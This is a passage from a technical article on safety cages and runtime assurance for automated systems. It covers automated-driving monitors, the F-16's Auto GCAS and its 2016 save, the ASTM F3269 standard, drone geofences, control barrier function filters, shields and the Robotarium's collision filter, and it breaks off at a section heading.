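One response, discussed in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021), is to check whether sensor data are plausible. Such checks can expose "ghost vehicles", which appear in the data but not on the road. Another response is to monitor the equipment. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) puts one layer of monitoring around the main computers and another around the whole vehicle, including its actuators and power supply. The two layers check each other, and the first takes over if the second fails. This extends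 the E-Gas idea of monitoring the monitor to a car that must keep driving after a fault.

### Using the cage as a teacher

Kuutti and colleagues also used the cage to improve the small network. They added the situations in which it had intervened to the training data, with the cage's brake command as the correct output, and trained the network for another 100,000 steps. Interventions fell from 360 to 198, and the smallest gap grew from 7.3 to 13.1 m. They didn't test the retrained network without the cage, so the result doesn't show whether it would still have crashed. The cage's brake commands are also only minimum values, and it gives none in situations its thresholds miss.

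In 2021 Kuutti and colleagues applied the cage to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. Such a network acts largely at random at first, so it crashes often and spends much of its time in useless situations. The cage blocked dangerous actions, and the network received a penalty for each intervention. This sped up learning and eliminated collisions during training. The networks were then tested without the cage in ordinary and deliberately hostile traffic. Those trained with the cage drove more safely than those trained without it. With the cage, even a small network that could not learn the task by reinforcement learning alone learned to drive without collisions.

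Lane changes are harder because several cars move at once. In *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (2025), simulated cars learned together how to change lanes, with rewards that encouraged headways of less than 0.5 s. Without a cage, the cars often left headways that short, and some crashed. With a cage, no headway fell below 0.5 s in three training runs. At 30 m/s, 0.5 s is only 15 m, which is less than the most optimistic row of the RSS table and the point at which the Surrey cage brakes fully. Whether 0.5 s is safe depends on how hard the cars can brake.

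*Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) replaces fixed thresholds with a neural network that learns to signal high risk using values derived from headway, time to collision and the braking needed to avoid a crash. A learned monitor may judge mixed situations better than separate thresholds. But an engineer can check the Surrey cage against a four-row table, and a cage built around a learned monitor would contain another black box to verify.

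### Is the car where it was designed to drive?

A correct distance rule doesn't help when leaves cover the camera or the car enters a kind of street its designers never considered. An automated car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to drive. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers the risks that arise when every component works as specified but the system can't handle the situation.

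Researchers at the Clausthal University of Technology in Germany developed a "dependability cage" for both problems. In its original form, one monitor checks whether the car obeys its safety requirements, and another checks whether the situation resembles those engineers tested during design. A new situation can trigger a safe reaction such as emergency braking, and the car also records it for further development. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) adapts the cage for a parcel van that drives itself to meet its postman. This version omits the monitor for new situations and enforces two requirements: the van must not hit static obstacles, and it may drive only while its camera images are valid.

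The cage works in three steps:

1. From the van's speed and steering angle, it calculates a clear zone that covers the braking path, and a larger focus zone around it.
2. It checks for obstacles in these zones with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It also checks that the camera images are sharp enough.
3. If the van violates either requirement, the cage triggers an emergency stop. Only a human safety driver, who may be in a remote control centre, can release the brake.

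In a narrow street, walls or parked cars may lie inside the zone even though the van could pass them safely. The remote driver can then select a slower driving mode with a smaller zone, since at half the speed the van needs only a quarter of the braking distance. The cage switches to the smaller zone only when a person requests it, and the remote driver then shares responsibility for the driving.

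Aniculaesei and colleagues tried the design on a model car and then on a full-size vehicle with eight lidar sensors and four cameras. They drove it towards a static obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h and adjusted the zones until it always stopped at least a metre away. They tested the camera check by hanging a cloth in front of the lens. The trials showed that the concept works at low speed but included no moving obstacles on the track, and the researchers left a quantitative evaluation for later.

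Other cages do check for unfamiliar situations. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians. Its cage uses a learned anomaly detector to look for camera images that differ from the training data, and a set of rules to check whether the scene obeys the laws of physics. They also describe Certified Control, a 2021 design in which the main controller must support each command with evidence, such as lidar data showing that the road is clear, and the monitor checks that evidence.

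Preventing false alarms took work even when the obstacles were static. Lidar on the full-size vehicle produced ghost points, and reflections from the ground could look like obstacles. After the researchers filtered out points by height and grouped the rest into objects, the vehicle drove several rounds of the track without an unnecessary stop. In a delivery fleet, a remote driver would have to deal with each such stop. If every van stopped needlessly once an hour and the driver took three minutes to examine the scene and release the brake, 20 vans would take up all of the driver's time.

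## From 2014: automatic ground collision avoidance and the aviation standard

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes the controls from the pilot just before the aircraft would hit the ground, and returns them once it is clear. Its engineers made it wait that long because a needless pull-up can spoil an attack or send the aircraft into the one flying beside it. According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, flying a working aircraft into the ground is the most common cause of aircraft losses and deaths in fighters.

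### Predicting one manoeuvre

Auto GCAS has no precomputed safe set. It keeps asking whether a single backup manoeuvre, started now, would still clear the terrain.

1. The system determines the aircraft's position and motion, using GPS and other navigation data.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled to wings level and pulled up at 5 g.
3. It compares that path with a digital terrain map, to which it adds safety buffers.
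4. If the path touches the buffered terrain, the system carries out the manoeuvre. Otherwise the pilot keeps control.
5. The system holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground, then hands back control.

A short calculation shows why the prediction has to be good. In a dive at angle γ and speed v, a pull of n times the aircraft's weight bends the path upwards at the rate g(n − cos γ)/v. Adding up the descent until the aircraft is level, at constant speed, gives a height loss of

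Δh = (v²/g) · ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)].

An aircraft pulling 5 g out of a 55° dive loses about 1,800 feet of altitude at 450 knots and 3,800 feet at 650 knots. If it is upside down, it has to roll upright first, and at 650 knots it loses another 900 feet for each second of rolling.

Reducing power would limit height loss, which grows with the square of the speed. But Auto GCAS can't move the throttle (The Aviationist, *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot*, 2016).

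### The dive of May 2016

In May 2016 a student pilot with an Arizona Air National Guard squadron passed out when a turn of about 8.3 g drained the blood from the pilot's brain. The engine was in full afterburner. The following altitudes, speeds and times come from Gizmodo, with the times counted here from the loss of consciousness.

| Time | Altitude | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Just over 17,000 ft | – | The pilot passes out and the nose drops |
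| 22 s | 12,320 ft | 587 knots | The instructor, in another F-16, radios "Two, recover!" |
| 24 s | 10,800 ft | 613 knots | Second call, with the nose 55° down |
| Almost 26 s | 8,760 ft | 652 knots | Third call, and Auto GCAS starts the recovery |

The event took just under 30 seconds, according to Fighter Sweep. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It had been losing about 900 feet per second, so it would have crashed if the same manoeuvre had started little more than three seconds later. To survive without the system, the student would have had to wake up, recognise the dive and pull equally hard within that time.

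### Why preventing collisions came third

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements in a surprising order: first do no harm, then do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

It also makes sense arithmetically. Suppose a pilot needs saving once in 100,000 flight hours. In all other hours, the system can only do harm. If it caused one fatal accident in 100,000 hours, it would kill as many pilots as it saved, even if it prevented every collision. A needless pull-up every 1,000 hours would mean a hundred false alarms for every rescue.

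Most of the published rules therefore specify when the system must not intervene. The last column gives the likely reason for each rule.

| Rule | Rank | What the rule avoids |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery during aerial refuelling | Do no harm | Pulling up into the tanker |
| No recovery at low speed or very high angle of attack | Do no harm | Stalling the aircraft |
| No recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed | Do no harm | Steering by false data |
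| The pilot can interrupt a recovery | Do no harm | A mistaken recovery that nobody can stop |
| No recovery during landing | Do not interfere | Treating every runway as a collision |
| The pilot can turn the system off | Do not interfere | Automatic pull-ups during a mission that doesn't allow them |

The speed rule follows from the 5 g pull. Lift grows with the square of the speed, so if the wings can only just carry the aircraft at 150 knots, it must fly √5 times as fast, or about 335 knots, to produce five times the lift. Below that speed, it can't perform the standard manoeuvre.

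Each of these rules also leaves some cases uncovered. The system does not help a pilot who passes out at low speed, or one who misjudges the ground while coming in to land. The developers accepted these missed detections so that pilots would leave the system on.

### One and a half seconds

Testing "do not interfere" requires a numerical measure, so the developers measured each intervention by its "time available". A value of zero means the recovery would just scrape the ground, and larger values mean the system acted earlier.

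In 1995 researchers studied when pilots would want to pull up. The pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and load factors, and started an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre was. From these results the developers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds of available time. An automatic recovery that starts with less than this counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

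This largely avoids the dispute over hard and soft limits in airliners. An Airbus pilot may reach the limit while deliberately pulling hard, whereas a fighter pilot who is awake and sees the ground should never reach the point where Auto GCAS acts. But it leaves little margin for error. In the student's dive, 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 1,350 feet, and an error of that size in the terrain map or the predicted path would eliminate the margin. For low flying, pilots can choose between a normal mode and a "min" mode with smaller buffers and less protection.

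During a psychological study of the system, one pilot predicted that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Although this was not a measured result, the developers had good reason to take it seriously, because the system cannot prevent any collisions when it is off. Hobbs and colleagues also report that having an off switch made pilots trust the system more.

The choice of manoeuvre helped too. The system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up, as pilots learn to do themselves, although an optimised escape path might clear a ridge by a wider margin. Using a single manoeuvre also let engineers verify it in advance. A related system for preventing collisions between aircraft chooses from nine manoeuvres.

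The pilot's ability to interrupt a recovery guards against the kind of accident that happened on Qantas flight 72, where the captain's stick briefly had no effect. But a pilot with spatial disorientation, who no longer knows which way is up, may feel sure that a correct recovery is wrong and fight it. Pilots who realise that they are disoriented can start an automatic recovery themselves.

### When the system disables itself

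Auto GCAS depends on correct data about which way is up. If the inertial navigation system failed and indicated that an upright aircraft was upside down, Auto GCAS could roll it onto its back and pull it into the ground. Hardware and software tests therefore check the parts that Auto GCAS relies on, and it is not allowed to act while any of those parts has failed.

After such a failure the pilot must avoid the ground unaided, possibly with faulty instruments. An accident in Taiwan illustrates the problem, although the aircraft did not have Auto GCAS. On 6 January 2026 an F-16V disappeared from radar off the east coast during night training. Chin (2026) reports in *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems* that the pilot, Captain Hsin Po-yi, had described a software anomaly and behaved as if he were disoriented. By May the air force considered a computer failure a possible cause,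 according to the Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026).

Many people in Taiwan asked why the aircraft had no Auto GCAS. A former F-16 instructor warned in NOWnews (2026) against blaming its absence, because the system gets its data from the mission computer and can't act if that computer fails. If a computer fault did cause the crash, it might have confused the pilot and disabled his protection at the same time. Similarly, in the Air France crash of 2009, a confused crew lost stall protection because of unreliable speed data.

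Taiwan had 139 such aircraft without the system. They are upgraded older F-16s whose flight controls were analogue, and Auto GCAS needs digital ones. In January the defence minister promised to equip them all by 2027, but in May the air force gave the completion date as the end of 2028. The United States released new flight-control software in July, and testing was still under way in October, according to Taiwan's Liberty Times (2026).

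### What twelve saves prove

Testing began on an F-16 in 2009. It covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries, and ended in the autumn of 2010 without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. By Ladkin and Littlewood's rule, this gives 95% confidence that the system fails in no more than about one activation in 560. This bound applies only to activations like those in the tests, with working sensors and an accurate terrain map.

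The Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months, the first during a steep strafing attack. Another F-16 pilot died in a crash in the same month as that first save. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the system, and the student in Arizona was its fourth save. The manufacturer's latest total, in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, is 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved in 12 incidents by November 2024.

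If 600 aircraft each flew 200 hours a year, twelve saves in ten years amount to one per 100,000 flight hours. This count can't give a failure rate because it leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent and the times it pulled up for no reason. It also can't show whether pilots take more risks because they trust the system. Crashes of aircraft without the system don't count against it, such as the 2001 crash that killed a test pilot and a photographer when their F-16 flew into the ground. The record for equipped aircraft is harder to judge without the number of their crashes and the cause of each. For example, Auto GCAS can't prevent a crash caused by a dead engine, or any crash when the pilot has turned it off.

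A save also doesn't always mean that the pilot would otherwise have died. In December 2025, a month before Captain Hsin's crash, another Taiwanese F-16 pilot passed out in a hard turn and fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet. His aircraft had no Auto GCAS either. The pilot of a second aircraft kept calling him on the radio until he woke up, and he landed safely. If an automatic recovery had started a few seconds earlier, it would probably have been counted as a save.

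The saves are still better evidence than most near misses, since Auto GCAS must record data about every recovery. Investigators can work out when the aircraft would have hit the ground and how long the pilot had to react, as the figures from Arizona show. Twelve well-documented cases would be strong evidence that the system prevents some deaths. Estimating how many would require comparing the rate of such crashes per flight hour in similar aircraft with and without it.

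The Air Force also introduced Auto GCAS on the F-35 in 2019. Asia Times reported early on that 92% of its F-35As had suitable software and that none had yet needed saving. At a rate of one save per 100,000 hours, a new fleet could fly for years before the system saved an aircraft.

### Smaller aircraft and invisible fences

An F-16 can usually pull up over a hill, but a small drone may not climb steeply enough. NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center in California, where the F-16 tests had taken place, adapted the idea for small drones and ran the software on a smartphone. Designs for such aircraft include at least three avoidance manoeuvres, typically a climb and a turn to either side. The system can wait until only one manoeuvre still clears the terrain, then fly it. This keeps false alarms rare, because the system need not intervene for a hill straight ahead while the drone can still turn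 away.

The cheaper electronics of a small drone also need monitoring. Hobbs and colleagues describe two simple checks. In the first, each component sends a regular "heartbeat" signal, and a missing signal shows that the component has stopped. In the second, the software rejects data outside a reasonable range.

Drones can also be dangerous when they stray over a crowd or towards an airport. Many autopilots have a geofence, a programmed boundary that the drone is not supposed to cross, but it offers little protection if the autopilot fails. NASA's Langley Research Center therefore developed Safeguard, an assured geofence that works independently of the autopilot. Safeguard compares the drone's position with zones that the drone must stay inside or outside. When the drone is close to violating a boundary, Safeguard can first trigger a warning or an evasive manoeuvre, and it cuts the power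 as a last resort.

A drone without power keeps moving forwards as it falls. From height h and at speed v, it travels about

v · √(2h/g)

before it reaches the ground, if one ignores air resistance and wind. At 15 m/s and a height of 100 m, that is 68 m, so the geofence has to act at least that far before the boundary. Cutting the power is a backup that hardly anything can prevent from working, but it destroys the drone and endangers anyone underneath. It would be a poor choice for an aircraft with passengers.

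Several such protections on one aircraft can conflict. For example, a terrain monitor may command a climb that would take a drone above an altitude limit enforced by another monitor. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace work on this problem to NASA Armstrong's Traveler project, whose researchers proposed resolving such conflicts by comparing risks. Here the terrain monitor should take priority, because entering forbidden airspace is usually less dangerous than hitting a hillside. These ideas influenced the aviation standard for safety cages.

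### The standard for functions nobody can certify

That standard is ASTM F3269, published by the standards organisation ASTM International. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The edition ASTM now lists as active, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to aircraft with pilots and to ground systems.

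The standard calls the primary controller the "complex function", meaning any hardware or software that hasn't gone through the usual aviation assurance process. It can be a neural network or an ordinary car component whose supplier won't release the source code. Four assured parts surround the complex function.

| Part | Its task | A requirement it must meet |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks incoming data before other parts use it | Test all data for consistency |
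| Safety monitor | Watches the complex function, the aircraft or both | Detect behaviour that would lead out of the safe state |
| Switch | Passes on one command | Take instructions only from the safety monitor |
| Recovery function | Serves as the backup controller | Have an output ready whenever the monitor selects it |

The input manager addresses a weakness that has recurred in cages since the 1980s. A compass heading may arrive as a number in the billions, so the input manager rejects anything outside 0 to 360 degrees. A heading of 90° would pass that check even if the aircraft were flying at 270°, so the input manager also uses known models of behaviour to compare independent measurements, such as the heading and the aircraft's changing position. While drafting the second edition, the committee debated whether the complex function's output should go through these checks before it reaches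 the monitor. The published version requires this, which helps protect the monitor from a malformed command.

As in Simplex, the monitor hands over control at an inner boundary to keep the aircraft from crossing an outer one. Designers have to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery when setting the distance between the boundaries.

They must also establish where the cage works at all. Let D_M be all the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect trouble, and D_R those in which at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The cage covers the overlap,

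D = D_M ∩ D_R,

and the aircraft may use the complex function only there. If a drone's monitor works up to 15 m/s and its recovery function up to 12 m/s, the limit is 12 m/s, however well the autopilot flies at 20. With several monitors and recovery functions, an overlap is not enough by itself. A monitor for engine faults and a recovery function for navigation faults may both work at 10 m/s without being of any use to each other. Nagarajan and colleagues accordingly ask for a monitor that can trigger a suitable recovery function at every operating point.

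The parts of the cage need the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed without the cage. If an autopilot failure could be catastrophic, the autopilot would normally require level A, the strictest in aviation, so the monitor, switch, input manager and recovery function must all reach level A. Developers therefore have to prove the safety of these simpler parts instead of the autopilot, to the same standard. The parts may perform less well than the autopilot but have to be safe wherever it operates. Developers can then update the autopilot after certification with less new paperwork, which was one of the committee's aims.

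Under the standard, keeping the aircraft within its bounds is mandatory, but setting the trigger so that the false-alarm rate is acceptable is only a recommendation, worded as "should". The developers of Auto GCAS, by contrast, ranked non-interference above preventing collisions. A manufacturer that met only the standard's mandatory requirements could build a cage that pilots would soon turn off.

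A person can be either the unassured function or a recovery function. In the standard's first example, a ground collision system, the pilot is the unassured function, since even a licensed pilot may become disoriented or pass out. In another example, a pilot is the second backup behind a machine-learning autopilot. But recovery functions are supposed to be assured, and ASTM notes that a licence doesn't cover every way a human can fail. A designer who relies on the pilot as a backup needs to show that the pilot will be alert and have enough time to react.

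### How regulators use it

Compliance with the standard doesn't certify an aircraft. A manufacturer derives requirements from it, writes them into the aircraft's specification, and shows through analysis and tests that the design meets them. The aviation authority then decides whether to accept this evidence. An employee of the US Federal Aviation Administration helped write the standard and contributed the autopilot example, but according to the 2021 edition, no accepted formal guidance yet existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. Authorities still normally required assurance of every component at the design stage.

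Under European rules, the requirements for medium-risk drone operations depend on an assessment of the particular mission, and they are less strict for flying over empty fields than over a town. An assessment for empty fields is only valid if the drone stays over them. The German Aerospace Center used this argument in a feasibility study for a cargo drone called ALAADy, in which a geofence ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area. Because this safety cage enforces the assumption behind the low risk rating, the authority needs less evidence about the autopilot.

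### When a cage is the wrong choice

The advice from Hobbs and colleagues to do without a cage where a simple controller would suffice is easy to express in numbers. Let p be the rate at which the controller alone would cause accidents, m the share of those that the cage misses, and f the rate at which the cage causes accidents of its own. With the cage, the total rate is mp + f, which is an improvement only if

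f < (1 − m)p.

Suppose the cage misses one dangerous situation in ten. If the controller alone would cause an accident every 100,000 hours, the cage prevents an average of 0.9 accidents in that time, so it reduces the risk as long as it causes fewer than 0.9 itself. If a simple, well-tested controller would cause only one accident every ten million hours, the cage must cause accidents a hundred times less often to reduce the risk. Engineers may then do better to spend the effort on the controller.

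ASTM advises designers not to use a cage as a substitute for good design of the complex function. If a cage misses one in 10,000 dangerous commands and the controller issues one such command a year, the expected time to an accident is 10,000 years. If the controller issues one every hour, the expected time falls to about fourteen months of continuous operation.

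## From 2014: filters that change a command as little as possible

Auto GCAS overrides all of the pilot's commands during a recovery, and the switch in the ASTM standard also passes on one controller's whole command at a time. This suits a fighter that needs saving once in 100,000 hours. A warehouse robot may come close to its limits every few seconds, and a switch would make it jerk each time, because the backup usually brakes at full force. The switch can also chatter, flipping rapidly between the two controllers. Keeping the backup in control for longer reduces chatter, but then the primary controller is in control less of the time, as Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*.

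A switch also discards the good part of a command. If a robot driving along a wall drifts slightly towards it, only the drift is dangerous, but a switch stops the robot altogether. A filter can correct the drift and leave the rest of the command alone.

### The control barrier function

The best-known filters of this kind use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

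ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, it may not fall at all.

Take a robot that drives towards a wall at exactly the commanded speed u. If h is the distance d to the wall, then ḣ = −u, and with α = 0.5 per second the condition becomes

u ≤ 0.5d.

Suppose the primary controller always commands 8 m/s. The table compares the filter, a clamp that caps the speed at 1 m/s, and a switch that checks ten times a second and stops the robot if the next step would take it into the wall.

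| Distance | Filter | Clamp | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 8 m/s | 1 m/s | 8 m/s |
| 10 m | 5 m/s | 1 m/s | 8 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s | 8 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.25 m/s | 1 m/s | 0 m/s |

The clamp makes the robot move slowly the whole way and still lets it hit the wall. The switch has to stop it instantly from 8 m/s, which no real robot can do. The filter first acts at 16 m, braking at 4 m/s² and then more and more gently. The robot therefore takes 4.2 seconds to get from there to the 2 m mark, instead of 1.75. With α = 2, the filter would not act until 4 m, but it would then have to start braking at 16 m/s².

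For most machines, the command is a list of several numbers. If the model has the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the machine moves without a command and g describes the effect of the command, the filter solves a small optimisation in every cycle:

minimise ‖u − u_p‖² subject to ∇h · (f + gu) ≥ −αh.

Here u_p is the primary controller's command, and ∇h contains the rate of change of h with respect to each state variable. The condition is linear in u, so standard software solves the problem quickly. If the robot 10 m from the wall is commanded to move at 8 m/s towards the wall and 3 m/s along it, the nearest permitted command reduces the speed towards the wall to 5 m/s and keeps the speed along it at 3 m/s.

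An early application was adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows the car behind slower traffic. *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (2023) dates this application to 2014. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) combined performance goals and safety conditions of this kind in a single optimisation.

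### Why the exact safe set is out of reach

The condition at the boundary dates from the 1940s, when the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved that a system stays in a set for ever if and only if h does not fall at any point on the set's boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) write in *Control Barrier Functions* that other mathematicians rediscovered this around 1970, and that engineers apparently did so again in the 2000s.

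Nagumo's condition is awkward to use in a cage because a digital controller acts at intervals, so the robot can cross the boundary between two checks. An earlier kind of control barrier function therefore required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, which would keep the robot from ever moving closer to the wall. The newer condition lets the robot approach but slows it down. Ames and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, this condition can be met for every bounded set that some controller could keep invariant.

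But the designer still has to find a suitable h, which means finding a safe set. Mathematicians call the largest one the viability kernel. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes it by treating safety as a game between the controller and the worst possible disturbance. In simplified form, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Divide the range of every state variable into small steps, which gives a grid of states, and mark all the states in which harm has occurred.
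2. Mark every further state from which a disturbance could force the machine into a marked state, whatever the controller commanded.
3. Repeat the second step until no new states appear. The unmarked states form the safe set.

The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, as does the table of stored simulations that Bak and colleagues ruled out for Simplex. At 100 values per variable, a grid for the six variables of a spacecraft approaching another one takes up eight terabytes, and a grid for the twelve variables of a typical quadcopter model would take up eight trillion terabytes. Engineers can reduce the memory needed by splitting a model into smaller parts, and they have used the method on quadcopters and for flight envelope protection. Hess and colleagues still judge it intractable for systems with many variables.

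### Simulating the backup, and what it costs

The solution is to simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state, as Auto GCAS does. A filter can use this simulation to calculate how a small change in the present command would shift each point on the predicted path, then pick the nearest command that satisfies the barrier condition at every point.

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) measured the disadvantage in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*. In their simulations, a 12 kg spacecraft with weak thrusters approached another spacecraft from almost 10 km away. It had to stay below 10 m/s along each axis, and its overall speed had to stay below 0.2 + 0.0041r m/s at a distance of r metres. The second limit has the same form as the rule for the wall, but allows 0.2 m/s at contact. It is 4.3 m/s at 1 km and 0.6 m/s at 100 m. The primary controller took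 no account of either limit.

The researchers compared switching with optimisation, testing each in two versions, one with a formula for the safe set and one with a simulated backup. The backup steered the spacecraft onto an elliptical parking orbit around its target, where it could stay without using fuel. The computing times are averages over 100 simulations, relative to the fastest filter.

| Filter | Computing time | Behaviour |
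|---|---|---|
| Switch with a formula | 1.00 | Held the spacecraft at the limit |
| Optimisation with a formula | 3.25 | Slowed it before it reached the limit |
| Switch with a simulated backup | 11.31 | Chattered between the controllers |
| Optimisation with a simulated backup | 13.33 | Looked the same as optimisation with a formula |

All four kept the spacecraft safe. Simulating the backup took the most computing time. For a filter that already does this, optimisation adds only 18% to the computing time, and in this test it removed the chattering. Dunlap and colleagues recommend a formula wherever engineers can find one, switching where processors are slow, and optimisation for real operations if the computer is fast enough.

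The test favoured the formulas for two reasons. The researchers calculated that the thrusters could always keep the spacecraft within the two limits, so they didn't have to search for a smaller safe set. The simulated backup also predicted only five seconds ahead. In that time the thrusters can change the speed along an axis by about 0.4 m/s, and they need two minutes to stop the spacecraft from 10 m/s. A five-second prediction therefore can't show that the spacecraft would reach its parking orbit. A longer prediction would show this but take more computing time.

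Dunlap and colleagues see the filter as one of several layers. If it is not enough or an operator wants to investigate, the backup takes over and keeps the spacecraft on the parking orbit. The last resort is a safe mode that points the solar panels at the Sun and the antenna at the Earth.

### Searching for a way out

A simulated backup tests only one manoeuvre. A predictive safety filter searches for command sequences that lead, without breaking a limit, to a small set of states known to be safe, such as standing still. It chooses the sequence whose first command is closest to the primary controller's, sends that command, and repeats the search in the next cycle.

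Hess and colleagues compare three filters on a vehicle that starts 8 m from an obstacle at 6 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and has a primary controller that never brakes. By their formulas, the switch applies full braking 3.6 m before the obstacle, while the barrier function, with α = 2, starts braking at 6.6 m and never exceeds about 4 m/s². The predictive filter's only known safe set is "standing still short of the obstacle". It still starts braking at nearly the same point as the switch, so it finds the edge of the largest safe set without a formula for it, but it brakes about as hard as the switch.

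The filter planned 1.5 seconds ahead, and the vehicle can slow by at most 7.5 m/s in that time. Above that speed, the filter would find no plan that ends at a standstill, even a kilometre from the obstacle. Planning further ahead solves this but takes longer to compute. For machines with nonlinear motion, Hess and colleagues also consider the solver's reliability and worst-case computing time a problem. If the solver fails to finish, the filter can follow the rest of its previous plan, which still leads to safety if the model is right.

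### Shields for systems that move in steps

Barrier functions need a state that changes smoothly. For a system that picks one of a few actions at a time, computer scientists use a shield, which determines the permitted actions in each state. Suppose a warehouse robot uses one unit of battery per time step, even when it waits, and must not run out before reaching its charger. It has five units left and is four steps away. Moving further away would leave four units for five steps, so the shield blocks it. Waiting would leave four units for four steps, which the shield allows, but after that the robot has to head straight for the charger.

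A program finds the permitted actions by working backwards from the harmful states, as in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Because the states are discrete from the start, the result has no rounding errors. The number of states still grows quickly, from 20,000 for one robot with 400 possible positions and 50 battery levels to 400 million for two such robots. Actions such as "wait" and "turn left" have no natural distance between them, so a shield often can't select the nearest safe action and may let the primary controller choose among those it allows. Hobbs and colleagues note that reinforcement learning researchers often use "shield" for any safety cage that is active during training.

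### Strangers' code on real robots

The Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech in Atlanta, lets people anywhere upload a control program and run it on real robots. It opened in August 2017 with nearly 100 robots (Georgia Tech, 2017), and Georgia Tech describes it as free of charge (*Sean Wilson, Collaborative Autonomy Branch Chief / Director of the Robotarium Lab*). Each program is a black box to the laboratory, which doesn't know what the program is meant to do.

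The laboratory's founder, Egerstedt (2020), recalls in the talk *Robotarium* that users soon began to break things, and that flying robots kept falling out of the air. Researchers also learn from ideas that fail, so forbidding bad programs was no solution. Pickem, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium*, had also wanted safety without overly constraining what users could run. Ordinary collision avoidance didn't suit the crowded arena because it often pushes robots apart with a force that rises steeply as they approach each other, which prevents them from working close together.

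The Robotarium's filter uses a barrier function for each pair of robots. The resulting conditions together define the set of safe commands (*The Robotarium*, 2016), and the filter sends the safe commands closest to the user's. In one experiment with 35 robots, and therefore 595 pairs, the user's program told every robot to drive through the same point in the middle of the arena. With the filter on, they spiralled around that point and got past each other, a manoeuvre nobody had programmed. In another demonstration, a large robot did not give way, and the filter moved the smaller ones out of its path.

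By September 2020 the Robotarium had more than 1,200 registered users, about 40% of whom had never run an experiment. Outside researchers had published over 100 peer-reviewed papers based on it. Wilson, Glotfelter and colleagues (2021), in a later paper also titled *The Robotarium*, report that users submitted 3,402 experiments in a year of autonomous operation, and that 0.76% of these (about 26, or one every two weeks) failed and needed a person to fix the problem. The 0.76% covers failures of every kind, so it isn't a collision rate.

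The filter doesn't protect every run, because users can get an exemption if they convince the staff that their program is safe. It can't stop hackers either, and Egerstedt mentions several cyber attacks. Conditions were also favourable, because the laboratory tracks the position of every robot and a collision damages equipment without endangering anyone.

### When the model is wrong

The proof behind a barrier function applies to a model, but real machines drift, slip and react late. If a moving floor carries the robot towards the wall at 0.3 m/s on top of its commanded speed, the rule u ≤ 0.5d lets it hit the wall at 0.3 m/s.

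If the boundary were a painted line, the robot would cross it and stop 0.6 m beyond. Past the line d is negative, so the rule requires the robot to back away, and it comes to rest where the two speeds cancel. Ames and colleagues regard this tendency to return as a practical advantage. The first version of the method lacked it because its function grew to infinity at the boundary and had no useful value beyond. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studied how errors in the model affect such filters.

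A designer who knows the greatest possible drift can subtract it, which gives u ≤ 0.5d − 0.3. The robot then never crosses the line, but if the floor doesn't move, it stops 0.6 m short. *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (2019) developed such an allowance for the Robotarium's wheeled robots.

A delayed response can be worse than drift. Suppose the robot approaches a commanded speed gradually, with a time constant of one second. If it is moving at 8 m/s when the filter first acts, 16 m from the wall, it hits the wall about three seconds later at 1.7 m/s, although every command satisfied the rule. The designer has to include the speed in h, for instance by subtracting the stopping distance from the distance to the wall. Such functions are hard to find for machines with more variables and limited motors. Hess and colleagues say that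 hand-built ones typically cover much less than the largest safe set.

### When no command is permitted

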